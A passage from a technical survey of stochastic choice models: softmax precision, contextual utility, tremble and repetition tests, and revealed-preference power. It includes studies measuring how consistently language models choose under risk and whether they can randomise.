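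Helzner tested how precisely such a Bayesian analysis recovers $\alpha$ from simulated choices. The 90 per cent interval contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations, which is exactly 90 per cent. Estimates of large values of $\alpha$ were less precise, and the prior tended to pull them down. Doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 reduced the typical error by 27 per cent, close to the 29 per cent expected if the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices. Replacing half of the 50 choices, none of which had stated odds, with gambles with known odds did not detectably improve the estimates, although the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

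### Fixing the utility scale

A value of $\alpha$ can be interpreted only if the units of utility are known. The softmax rule uses only the product of $\alpha$ and the utility gap, so multiplying every utility by 100 and dividing $\alpha$ by 100 leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The invented agent's $\alpha$ of 0.133 when utility is measured in dollars becomes 0.00133 when it is measured in cents.

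Helzner fixes the scale by giving the worst outcome in an experiment a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If the invented data set's prizes run from 0 to 200 dollars and utility is linear, the agent's $\alpha$ on this scale is 0.133 × 200, or about 27. Adding one menu with a prize of 400 dollars would double $\alpha$ to about 53, even if the agent still treated a 10-dollar gap the same way. Values of $\alpha$ from experiments with different outcomes are therefore not comparable, even when the experiments all use a scale from 0 to 1.

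The choice of scale also affects the model's predictions when the stakes change. If $\alpha$ per dollar stays the same, multiplying every prize by ten multiplies the gaps by ten and nearly eliminates errors, whereas if $\alpha$ on the 0-to-1 scale stays the same, the error rate doesn't change. We can only find out which assumption is closer to the truth by running an experiment at both levels of stakes.

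### When people differ in risk aversion

A more cautious person should choose the safer option more often, but the softmax rule doesn't guarantee this. Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, shows that the problem affects the standard models of choice under risk.

Suppose an experiment has prizes from 0 to 150 dollars, and one menu offers either 100 dollars for certain or an even chance of 50 or 150. Anne has utility $x^{0.1}$ and Bob has the less cautious $x^{0.5}$. Both prefer the certain 100. On a scale where 0 dollars has a utility of 0 and 150 dollars has a utility of 1, the utility of the certain option exceeds the expected utility of the gamble by 0.012 for Anne and 0.028 for Bob. Anne's gap is smaller because her utility curve is almost flat between 50 and 150 dollars. Under the softmax rule with an $\alpha$ of 50 for both, Anne takes the certain option 65 per cent of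 the time and Bob takes it 80 per cent of the time.

Wilcox's remedy, called contextual utility, divides the gap by the range of utilities on the menu itself. For a choice between $S$ and $T$, when the worst and best outcomes on the menu are $z_1$ and $z_3$, the probability of choosing $S$ depends on

$$\lambda\,\frac{EU(S)-EU(T)}{U(z_3)-U(z_1)}.$$

Anne's gap becomes 0.118 and Bob's becomes 0.066. With a precision of 20, Anne now takes the safe option 91 per cent of the time and Bob 79 per cent, which is the right order. The idea comes from experiments on perception, where people confuse two tones more often when the full set spans a wider range. According to Wilcox, the model explained one data set at least as well as its competitors and predicted especially well.

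Another possible solution is to give each person a separate $\alpha$. In the 2007 preprint of the paper, Wilcox estimated risk aversion and precision separately for 53 people who had each made 500 choices. The logarithm of precision rose almost linearly with risk aversion. The rise was just steep enough for more risk-averse people to choose the safer option more often on that experiment's menus, but it would not have been steep enough on new menus with prizes of 100, 150 and 200 pounds. The pattern also suggests that an $\alpha$ estimated together with someone's utility curve partly reflects the curve and its units, so a high value does not necessarily mean that the person chose more carefully.

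Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, argue that models that add random errors to utility can give misleading estimates of attitudes to risk or delay. Their 2015 working paper gives an example in which people choose between a certain 5 dollars and a gamble that pays 60 dollars with probability 0.1 and 1 dollar otherwise. They use a standard family of utility curves with a risk-aversion parameter $\omega$, where 0 means that every dollar counts equally. The probability of choosing the gamble should fall steadily as $\omega$ rises, but under the softmax rule it starts to rise again when $\omega$ passes 0.75. With an $\alpha$ of 1, a person with an $\omega$ of 0.5 and a person with an $\omega$ of about 1.15 both pick the gamble 24.5 per cent of the time, so the analyst can't tell from this menu which of them made the choices.

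Their alternative is a random parameter model, where the chooser's risk aversion varies from one occasion to the next and the chooser always maximises expected utility for the current value. From the choices of 253 people, they estimated average risk aversion at 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with their own. Among the most cautious people, the two estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. They report that contextual utility doesn't solve the problem for gambles with more than three possible outcomes. The random parameter model gives zero probability to any option that is worse at every level of risk aversion, so one careless choice of such an option contradicts it. The criticism of random utility models is contested, for example in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model. A comment on Apesteguia and Ballester (2018)*.

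Despite both critiques, the analyst can still estimate $\alpha$ if the reference utility is fixed in advance, because the gaps are then known numbers and the probability of a hit rises steadily with $\alpha$. Difficulties arise when the analyst estimates risk aversion from the same choices or compares the sensitivity of people with different utility curves.

### Using the rate to check a prior

It is easier to judge whether a maximising rate of 0.78 is plausible for a language model than whether an $\alpha$ of 20 is. Helzner, in a preprint of July 2026, uses the rate to check whether a prior is plausible. He draws values of $\alpha$, beliefs and utilities from the prior, simulates choices on the experiment's menus, and counts how often each simulated agent chooses the option that maximises its expected utility. If nearly all the simulated agents choose almost at random, the prior nearly rules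 out capable agents before any data are considered.

His first prior had a median $\alpha$ of 1, with about 90 per cent of values between 0.2 and 5.2. It worked well for his small simulated studies, where the best and worst options on a menu were typically 0.52 apart. In his experiments with language models the difference was only 0.10 to 0.20, so the same prior implied rates close to chance.

He therefore tried twelve other priors and chose one for each task. For decisions about which insurance claims to investigate, the prior he chose had a median $\alpha$ of about 20 and implied a maximising rate of about 78 per cent. For gambles on urns, where the options were closer together, the median had to be about 33 to imply a rate of about 76 per cent.

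These rates describe simulated agents, not language models. Helzner chose the range as plausible for the application rather than deriving it from data. He kept the priors wide, with 90 per cent of values between 5.5 and 67 for insurance and between 10 and 124 for urns, so that the models' choices could still change the estimates.

### Two language models at five temperatures

Helzner then estimated $\alpha$ for two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see whether sensitivity falls as the sampling temperature rises. Each model did both tasks at five temperatures, from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude, the maximum its interface allowed. One task used a pool of 30 claims and the other a pool of 30 gambles. From each pool he made about 100 menus of two, three or four options, and he presented each menu three times with the options in different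 positions. Each model therefore made about 300 choices per task at each temperature, for a total of about 6,000 across both models.

Each model first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then chose among the assessments rather than the original descriptions. Another program turned each assessment into a list of 32 numbers, which the statistical model used to infer the chooser's beliefs. Helzner estimated those beliefs, the utilities of the outcomes and $\alpha$ together.

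The table shows the estimated change in $\alpha$ for each one-unit increase in temperature.

| Model and task | Change in α | 90% credible interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

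GPT-4o's sensitivity fell with temperature in both tasks. On the urns, the median estimate fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. How much such a fall lowers the maximising rate depends on the gap between the options. On two-option menus with a gap of 0.02, the rate would drop from 0.90 to 0.74, but with a gap of 0.1 it would stay above 0.99.

The evidence supports an overall decline in $\alpha$ as temperature rises, but the probability that $\alpha$ fell at all four increases was only 0.12 for insurance and 0.09 for urns. The overall decline remained when Helzner refitted the data with three other priors for each task. GPT-4o's slope stayed between −22.6 and −30.7 for insurance and between −36.8 and −44.8 for urns.

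Random sampling of words probably doesn't account for all of GPT-4o's errors. If a model's internal scores for its answers were proportional to expected utility, the sampling temperature would divide $\alpha$, so lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 would more than triple $\alpha$. On the urns, $\alpha$ rose only from 84 to 107. Some of GPT-4o's choices may have departed from the fitted ranking for reasons unrelated to sampling, and the prior may also have lowered the highest estimates of $\alpha$.

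Both of Claude's results are inconclusive. Helzner calculated how steep the decline would have to be for the insurance data to give a 95 per cent probability that $\alpha$ falls. Claude's estimated slope has a standard deviation of 22.1, so the smallest detectable decline is 1.645 × 22.1, or about 36 per unit of temperature. This is twelve times the estimated slope and more than half of Claude's average $\alpha$ of 67.5. A decline as steep as GPT-4o's on the same task would have been too small to detect. Helzner made no such calculation for Claude's urn choices, but the interval for that slope also includes both a steep decline and a moderate rise.

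Claude's narrower range of temperatures was part of the problem. If its estimates of $\alpha$ had been equally precise but spread over GPT-4o's five temperatures, the detection limit would have been about 25. The data therefore don't establish that temperature affects the two models differently. On insurance, the probability that GPT-4o's decline was steeper than Claude's is 0.82, and it hardly changes when Helzner leaves out GPT-4o's highest temperature.

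### What the estimate of α includes

Temperature affected both the written assessments and the choices among them, so a lower $\alpha$ could come from worse assessments, worse choices or both. Converting the text into numbers could also matter, since Helzner used an OpenAI program for both models and it may have missed distinctions that Claude relied on. His $\alpha$ therefore measures the whole procedure. GPT-4o's $\alpha$ declined similarly in both tasks, which suggests that the insurance material alone didn't cause the decline, but doesn't show which stage did.

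The statistical model could also fit almost any pattern of beliefs, because it used 32 numbers for each of only 30 items and was constrained mainly by its prior. A language model that always preferred the claim with the longest description could therefore get a high $\alpha$, because the analysis could find beliefs that made those claims look best. A high $\alpha$ is evidence of a stable ranking that expected utility can represent. The analyst would need independent evidence about the beliefs to learn whether the ranking reflects good judgement about the claims.

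The same flexibility makes it hard to detect ambiguity aversion, the reluctance to bet when the odds are unknown. If a model avoids every urn whose contents are partly hidden, its choices can be fitted by assuming it expects to lose on those urns, and the estimated $\alpha$ can still be high. If pessimistic beliefs can't reproduce the pattern, the aversion lowers $\alpha$ and looks like noise. The urn results therefore can't show whether either language model was averse to ambiguity. A low $\alpha$ can also come from a chooser that follows a decision theory other than expected utility, or whose preferences change during the experiment.

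Each estimate also depends on the particular 30 claims or gambles used. With another pool, the gaps between the options might be larger, or choices might respond differently to temperature. The intervals may also be too narrow, since the analysis counts the three presentations of each menu as separate choices.

On the urns at temperature 0, the median $\alpha$ was 110 for GPT-4o and 85 for Claude, but Helzner rejects ranking the models by rationality. He uses $\alpha$ only for comparisons within one experimental design. Even within this design, each model wrote its own assessments, so they did not choose among identical descriptions.

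## Telling random, noisy and deterministic choosers apart

The softmax rule is only one explanation for why an agent fails to choose the best option. Three agents could each choose the option with the higher expected value on 75 per cent of two-option menus, but through different processes.

A fixed chooser gives the same answer whenever it sees the same menu. In this example it has square-root utility while the analyst counts dollars, and they disagree on a quarter of the menus, so its rate is 0.75. A softmax chooser can pick the worse option on any menu. If every utility gap is 10 dollars, an $\alpha$ of 0.11 per dollar gives it a rate of 0.75. A trembler takes the best option half the time and otherwise flips a coin, so its rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With one answer per menu and equal gaps, the analyst sees the same rate from all three.

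### Asking the same question twice

Repeating the menus identifies the fixed chooser. If an agent picks option $a$ with probability $P(a)$ on each try, and the tries are independent, two tries agree with probability $\sum_a P(a)^2$. This probability is 1.0 for the fixed chooser and 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 for both the softmax chooser and the trembler.

In practice an agent's chance of a hit usually varies from menu to menu. If its average on two-option menus is $R$ and its variance across menus is $V$, then

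$$\text{agreement} = R^2+(1-R)^2+2V.$$

The lowest possible agreement at a rate of 0.75 is therefore 0.625. A softmax chooser that maximises expected utility 60 per cent of the time on hard menus and 90 per cent of the time on an equal number of easy ones has the same rate but an agreement of 0.67, so agreement somewhat above the minimum is not a sign of different utilities.

Repeating even a short set of problems can help distinguish a deterministic chooser from a noisy one. Suppose the invented agent faces its twelve problems again, and every other option is 10 dollars worse than the best one. If it follows a fixed rule, such as avoiding any option that might pay nothing, it will repeat all twelve choices. The softmax chooser fitted to its 8 hits would repeat about 6.1 of them on average, and all twelve only about once in 4,400 attempts. A trembler with the same overall rate would also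 repeat about 6.1, so a second pass doesn't help distinguish it from the softmax chooser.

The options should appear in a different order on the second pass. An agent that always takes the first option listed will make identical choices on both passes if the order stays the same, but its choices will match only at the chance rate if the options are shuffled.

### Separating softmax errors from trembles

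A softmax chooser makes fewer errors as the utility gap grows, whereas a trembler's error rate stays the same. The table compares the two on two-option menus, with both agents' maximisation rates set to 0.75 at a gap of 10 dollars.

| Utility gap | Softmax: rate | Softmax: agreement | Trembler: rate | Trembler: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 5 dollars | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
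| 10 dollars | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 20 dollars | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 40 dollars | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

Menus with large gaps are especially useful for telling the softmax chooser from the trembler. On twenty menus with a gap of 40 dollars, the softmax chooser gets every one right 78 per cent of the time, and the trembler 0.3 per cent of the time. Real agents may make both kinds of error, in which case their error rate falls as the gap grows but never reaches zero. On very easy two-option menus, the error rate is then about half the tremble probability, because a random choice is right half the time. An agent that still misses 3 per cent of these menus probably trembles on about 6 per cent of its choices.

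Varying the gap without repeating the menus can mislead, because a deterministic chooser can produce the softmax pattern. In the earlier choice between a certain amount and a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars, someone with square-root utility fails to maximise expected value only when the certain amount is between 25 and 50 dollars, so every miss has a gap below 25 dollars. Their rate of maximising expected value rises with the gap, as a noisy maximiser's would, although they never choose at random. Only repeating the menus would reveal the difference, because this person would make the same choice from a menu every time.

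### What coin flips would score

Repetition measures need chance baselines too. For a uniform random chooser on a menu of $N$ options, two tries agree with probability $1/N$. Decisiveness, the share of tries that go to the agent's most frequent answer, has a less obvious baseline. Someone who flips a coin ten times rarely gets exactly five heads, and whichever side comes up more often counts as the most frequent answer. For an even number of tries $m$ on a two-option menu, the expected decisiveness of a coin flipper is

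$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2^{m+1}}\binom{m}{m/2}.$$

This gives 0.75 for two tries, 0.62 for ten, 0.59 for twenty and 0.56 for fifty. So a decisiveness of 0.62 over ten tries is no evidence of a preference, and scores from ten tries are not comparable with scores from fifty. Agreement, averaged over all pairs of tries, avoids this problem because its expected value for a uniform random chooser is $1/N$ however many tries there are.

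### Decisive models that do not maximise

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, measured decisiveness in 20 language models and compared them with 360 people in the United States. They built the experiment from three pairs of prospects.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 with probability 0.33 | 96 with probability 0.34 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
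| 2 | 5,000 with probability 0.80 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 7 with probability 0.10 | 4 with probability 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair of options appeared once with possible gains and once with possible losses. Some prompts stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options and varied whether the model had to explain its choice. This produced 324 questions per model, and they asked each question ten times.

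They defined decisiveness as the average of $\max(p, 1-p)$ over all conditions, where $p$ is the share of answers for one of the two prospects. Order consistency is 1 minus the average change in $p$ when the options swap places. To measure closeness to an expected-payoff maximiser, they correlated each model's values of $p$ with the maximiser's, which are always 0 or 1.

The models fell into two groups. Frontier models trained to reason through problems before answering, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations with the maximiser of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5. Ge and colleagues describe all the models as rather decisive, with the reasoning models generally more so. The groups differed more in order consistency than in decisiveness, as swapping the options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational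 ones.

An agent can be perfectly decisive without maximising expected payoff. One that always takes the first option has a decisiveness of 1, an order consistency of 0 and, when the orders are balanced, a maximising rate of 0.5. Perfect order consistency doesn't guarantee a high rate either. Someone who values a gain at its square root, and a loss at minus the square root of its size, would take B in all three gain problems and A in all three loss problems. They would give the same answers every time and in either order, but would agree with the expected-payoff maximiser in only two of the six problems, compared with an average of three for a coin flipper.

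The correlation ignores how large the differences in $p$ are. An agent that took the better option 60 per cent of the time in every condition would have a correlation of 1 with the maximiser, despite a maximising rate of only 0.60. The reasoning models' high correlations are convincing because those models were also highly decisive. Ge and colleagues also calculated squared errors, which would penalise the 60 per cent agent, and report that the two measures usually led to the same conclusions.

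People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the maximiser's, and their pooled decisiveness was lower than the models'. The lower decisiveness may partly reflect disagreement between people rather than randomness within each person, because Ge and colleagues treated all 360 people as a single population, whereas each model's figure comes from repeated answers by the same model. If half the people always took A and half always took B, the pooled decisiveness would be 0.5, although every individual would be perfectly decisive.

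The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the choices with stated probabilities has a related problem. For losses, its estimate of how closely people's choices followed the fitted values was 0.01, the lowest value allowed, which would mean that people chose almost at random. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 189, so the data are also compatible with quite systematic choices.

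### Why people change their answers

An experimenter can measure how consistent a person is only by showing them the same menu more than once. In the 75-decision lottery experiment mentioned earlier, from *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) showed 308 people each of the 15 menus five times, without telling them any results in between. Other researchers have interpreted changed answers as noise around a stable utility function, and Dohmen and Gerasimou cite Hey and Orme (1994) as an example. They themselves examine how many of the changes could come from indifference.

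The analysis combined each person's five answers to a menu, so someone who took one lottery three times and another twice counted as accepting both. For 80 people (26 per cent), all 75 decisions fitted a single ranking of the lotteries. Of these people, 34 had no ties in their ranking, and the other 46 passed only because the analysis allowed indifference. Counting every changed answer as an error would have misjudged those 46, more than half of the consistent group.

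Because the test allows indifference, a person who chooses at random could pass by appearing indifferent between all the options. Repeating each menu five times makes this unlikely, since the person would have to pick every option on every menu at least once. With these menus of two, three or four lotteries, that would happen less than once in 200 attempts.

People also became more consistent as the experiment went on. In the first round of 15 decisions, 34 per cent chose in line with a ranking without ties, compared with 57.5 per cent in the last. The average time per decision fell from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds. Some early changes of mind are therefore better described as learning than as permanent noise, and comparing the first round with the last would understate how consistent people had become by the end. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's simulations of random choosers, only about the most consistent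 2.5 per cent came within two decisions of fitting a ranking in one round. Among the real participants, 56 per cent were within one decision in the first round and 78.5 per cent in the last.

Two of the menus can be used to check for trembles, because in each of them one lottery was at least as good as the other at every level of prize. Only 21 people failed this check in the first round and 9 in the last. Random picks could account for all of these failures if the tremble probability were about 7 per cent in the first round and 3 per cent in the last. Trembles this rare can't explain why 60 per cent of people contradicted themselves somewhere in the first round. A large gap in expected value can't explain the low error rate either, because the better lottery was worth only one pound or euro more on average. People may find such pairs easy to compare, which neither the softmax rule nor a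 constant tremble takes into account.

Some people randomise on purpose. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, cites an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) in which 29 per cent of participants paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries. Indifference can't explain the payment. The expected utility of the coin flip is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}EU(a)+\tfrac{1}{2}EU(b)\le \max\{EU(a),EU(b)\},$$

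so an expected-utility maximiser might accept a free coin when the lotteries tie, but would never pay for one. Someone who flips a coin in their head looks like a noisy chooser when the menu is repeated. Offering an actual coin at a price is one way to tell deliberate randomising from error.

### When choices and prices disagree

Experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic in the early 1970s showed that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher selling price on the large one. Researchers can give a language model the same test in separate conversations. But if its answers vary between conversations, some choices will conflict with its prices by chance, even if both come from one stable ranking.

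Let $p$ be the share of answers that choose the safer bet and $q$ the share of price comparisons that value it more highly. For independent answers, the expected rate of conflict is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q.$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.7, choices and prices conflict 42 per cent of the time, even though both favour the safer bet to the same degree. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.3, they conflict 66 per cent of the time. Noise alone can't explain the conflicts in the second case, because a share of at least $|p-q|$ must conflict however the analyst pairs up the answers. That minimum is 60 per cent in the second case and zero in the first.

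With few samples, chance alone tends to push this minimum above zero. If both true shares are 0.5 and the analyst has ten choices and ten independent price comparisons, the observed shares will differ by 0.18 on average. Averaging the signed difference $p-q$ over many pairs of bets removes this bias because chance differences cancel out, but averaging $|p-q|$ does not. The signed difference also equals the rate of choosing the safer bet while pricing the riskier one higher, minus the rate of the opposite conflict. Pure noise around a common ranking makes the two kinds of conflict equally frequent, so a lasting excess of one kind means that choosing and pricing favour different bets.

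### Whether language models can randomise

A language model produces text by random sampling, so its choices might also be random when they should be. Foster tested this with six models, partly through a game called matching pennies. One player wins more by matching the other's choice and the other by avoiding a match, so a predictable player can be exploited. In equilibrium both players randomise, and each player's two actions have equal expected utility. Every choice then maximises expected utility, so the maximising rate can't show whether an agent is randomising properly.

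In the symmetric version of the game, when the model Gemma 4 reasoned before answering and its task was to match, it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Its choices split exactly 50–50 between the two actions only because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts. Two replies to the same prompt always agreed, whereas replies from a player choosing at random would be expected to agree 50 per cent of the time.

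Foster also gave the models a simpler task with no opponent, in which they had to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in only 6 of 960 replies, compared with about 166 expected if it had followed the instruction.

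When the models could see their earlier choices, their answers were not independent random draws. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models switched letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would do so in about 12. Repeating a menu within one conversation may therefore give agreement far below chance, because the model balances its answers. Using a fresh conversation for each try avoids this.

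The models did much better with a tool that returned a random number. Across the nine stated probabilities, the average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, close to what perfect randomising would give with the same number of replies. The models could evidently turn a random number into a choice but couldn't produce the randomness themselves. In the game, several models often didn't use the tool and remained exploitable.

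Sampling temperature changes these results too. Foster counted the game prompts on which at least 95 per cent of a model's immediate answers were the same. When the temperature rose from 0.25 to the highest setting that still gave reliable answers, the count fell from 122 to 2 of 216 prompts for Qwen3.8, but only from 201 to 152 for Gemma 4. High agreement at one temperature is therefore not evidence that a model will be as consistent at another.

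### Ranking random choosers by rationality

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) compares the rationality of agents whose choices vary, without specifying a reference utility. For a threshold $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, an option is acceptable if the agent chooses it at least $\lambda$ times as often as the option it chooses most from that menu. The agent passes at $\lambda$ if the acceptable options on all the menus fit one transitive ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked. One agent is at least as rational as another if it passes at every threshold where the other passes. The paper's index of rationality is the share of thresholds at which the agent passes.

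In one example, an agent chooses X over Y 80 per cent of the time, Y over Z 67 per cent of the time, and Z over X 67 per cent of the time. At thresholds above 1/2, only the more frequent choice in each pair is acceptable, which creates a cycle, so the agent fails. At thresholds between 1/4 and 1/2, both options are acceptable in two of the pairs and the cycle disappears. When all three options are available, the agent chooses X and Z each six times as often as Y. It therefore also fails between 1/6 and 1/4, because Y is acceptable when paired with either X or Z but not when all three are available. The agent passes at the remaining thresholds, and its index is 5/12.

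A uniform random chooser scores a perfect 1 on this index because it takes every option equally often, as someone indifferent between them all might. An earlier measure by Apesteguia and Ballester, which doesn't allow indifference, ranks the same behaviour as the least rational of all. Choice frequencies can't settle the disagreement, since they are the same whether the agent is indifferent or inattentive. If one option is plainly better, such as 100 dollars instead of 10, indifference is no longer a believable explanation, but recognising this requires an assumption about what the agent wants.

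Trembles have a surprising effect on the index. Ok and Tserenjigmid find that making trembles rarer raises it only when they are already below some threshold. The case of three options shows why. If the agent picks uniformly at random with probability $t$ and otherwise takes its favourite, the index works out as

$$1-\frac{t(1-t)}{(2-t)(3-2t)}.$$

The index falls from 1 when the agent never trembles to 0.90 when $t$ is about 0.71, then climbs back to 1 when every choice is random. The trembler with a maximising rate of 0.75 on pairs has a $t$ of 0.5 and an index of 0.92, so it ranks below a coin flipper, whose maximising rate on the same pairs is 0.50. The softmax chooser and the fixed chooser both score 1, so the index doesn't distinguish either of them from someone choosing entirely at random.

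## Choices from budgets and tests that assume no particular utility function

An analyst can check whether an agent's choices contradict one another without knowing what the agent wants. The simplest contradiction is a preference cycle, such as choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

### How often random choices form a cycle

Choosing by coin flip between each pair of three options produces a cycle one time in four, so 25% is the chance baseline for the low cycle rates reported earlier for large language models.

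A noisy agent can come close to that level while still choosing fairly well. If it ranks X above Y above Z and picks the higher-ranked option of each pair with probability $p$, it forms a cycle with probability

$$p^2(1-p)+p(1-p)^2=p(1-p).$$

This is 9 per cent when $p$ is 0.9 and 21 per cent when $p$ is 0.7. An agent that gets 70 per cent of its comparisons right is therefore hard to tell from one that chooses at random by its cycles alone.

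The number of options also matters. With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n!$ possible rankings, so a coin flipper avoids cycles altogether with probability

$$\frac{n!}{2^{\,n(n-1)/2}}.$$

If someone flips a coin to choose between each pair of options, the chance that all the choices fit a single ranking is 75 per cent for three options, 38 per cent for four, 12 per cent for five and 2 per cent for six. Perfect consistency is therefore weak evidence of a ranking when there are three options, but strong evidence against coin flipping when there are six.

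A lack of cycles is not strong evidence against every simple habit. An agent that always takes the first option listed will never form a cycle if the analyst lists each pair in alphabetical order, because its choices then follow the alphabet. If the analyst shuffles each pair, the same agent forms a cycle among three options one time in four.

### Menus with a continuum of options

In many economic experiments, people divide a budget instead of choosing from a short list. For example, an agent might have 60 tokens to spend on two kinds of ticket. A fair coin flip determines which kind pays, and each winning ticket is worth one dollar. Heads tickets cost 1 token and tails tickets cost 2, and the agent can buy fractions of a ticket. It can buy 60 heads tickets, 30 tails tickets or any mixture on the line between them.

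If utility is the number of dollars, the best choice is 60 heads tickets, with an expected value of 30 dollars. The chance baseline for choosing exactly that is zero, so the analyst needs another standard. The analyst could allow a tolerance and count a choice as a hit if at least 95 per cent of the tokens go on heads tickets, which a random spender would achieve 5 per cent of the time. Alternatively, the analyst could score the expected value of each choice as a share of the best available. A random spender averages 22.50 dollars, or 75 per cent of the best.

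Both methods need a reference utility. Without one, the analyst can test whether any utility function could explain the choices. The probability that random choices would pass this test then replaces the chance baseline.

### Contradictory choices from two budgets

Suppose the agent now gets a second budget of 60 tokens on which the prices are reversed, so that heads tickets cost 2 and tails tickets cost 1. It makes these two choices:

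| Choice | Heads tickets | Tails tickets | Cost on the first budget | Cost on the second budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the first budget | 10 | 25 | 60 | 45 |
| B, from the second budget | 22 | 16 | 54 | 60 |

The agent chose A when it could have bought B and had 6 tokens left, then chose B when it could have bought A and had 15 left. Since it could have spent the spare tokens on more tickets, the first choice implies that it prefers A to B, and the second implies the opposite.

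The revealed preference approach infers an agent's preferences from what it chose and what else it could have afforded. Choosing a bundle reveals a preference for it over every other affordable bundle. These preferences can form chains, so if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain leads from A to C, the agent never chose C at prices where A cost less than C. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that choices from ordinary budgets satisfy GARP exactly when maximising some continuous, increasing utility function could have produced them.

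People who make dozens of choices rarely pass an exact test, so researchers usually report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, the largest share of every budget that the analyst can keep without leaving a contradiction. In the example, B costs 54 tokens on the first budget. Shrinking that budget to just under 54 tokens, or 90 per cent of its original size, makes B unaffordable and removes the evidence that the agent liked A better. Removing the evidence that the agent liked B better would require shrinking the second budget to 75 per cent. The smaller cut is enough, so the index is 0.90.

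The agent thus wasted as much as 10 per cent of a budget, even under the preferences that best fit its choices. The index depends on the worst contradiction, so one mistake in fifty choices can lower it as much as repeated mistakes of the same size. Researchers commonly accept scores of at least 0.95 or 0.90 as close enough to consistent, but these cut-offs are conventions.

### What a random consumer would score

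The two ticket budgets cross where the agent has 20 tickets of each kind. A contradiction requires fewer than 20 heads tickets on the first budget and more than 20 on the second. Someone who splits the tokens at random does each of these one time in three, so they contradict themselves one time in nine and pass the test 89 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of people passed, they would have done barely better than random spenders.

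In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed simulating such consumers to measure a test's power, which is the probability that random choices fail it. The two-budget test has a power of 0.11. Adding budgets that cross in other places raises the power, but adding budgets that never cross doesn't, because choices from two budgets can't contradict each other if one budget lies entirely outside the other. A test with only two such budgets has zero power. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, note a similar problem in annual household data, where incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. A household can then pass every year without the test being demanding.

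Reinhard Selten's index of predictive success combines the pass rate and the power by subtracting the random consumers' pass rate from the real subjects', so it runs from −1 to 1. A pass rate of 95 per cent gives an index of 0.06 on the two ticket budgets, but 0.95 on a test that random consumers always fail.

Andreoni and colleagues use two experiments as examples. In one, people divided money between themselves and someone else, and 9 per cent violated GARP. In the other, people traded off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and 44 per cent violated GARP. Uniform random consumers failed the first test 75 per cent of the time and the second 91 per cent of the time. Subtracting their pass rate from the participants' pass rate gives a predictive success of 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 for the first experiment and 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47 for the second. The correction narrows the gap between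 the experiments from 0.35 to 0.19 because the first test was easier to pass.

### More realistic random consumers

Critics object that nobody spends money by picking a random point on a budget line. If two budget lines cross far from where people actually choose, simulated consumers who choose uniformly at random will often make inconsistent choices, but real people won't, even if they have no stable preferences. The simulation then overstates how demanding the test was.

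Andreoni and colleagues compare several alternatives that use the observed choices. The table shows how often each kind of simulated consumer violated GARP.

| Simulated consumer | Sharing money | Risky prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random on every budget | 75% | 91% |
| Random, but centred on the average choice from each budget | 44% | 86% |
| Each choice copied from a randomly selected subject | 77% | 75% |
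| Each choice copied mainly from subjects with similar other choices | 36% | 49% |
| A real subject's choices plus noise of 5% of each budget line's length | 23% | 44% |
| *The real subjects* | *9%* | *44%* |

Copying choices from different subjects keeps the simulated choices in the region where people choose, but it also mixes tastes. A simulated consumer who is selfish on one budget and generous on the next will look inconsistent, even if both of the people copied were consistent. Copying mainly from similar subjects reduces this problem, but the analyst must decide how similar they have to be, and a strict enough rule reproduces the original data. For the money-sharing experiment, the test's power ranges from 23 to 77 per cent, depending on the simulated consumer.

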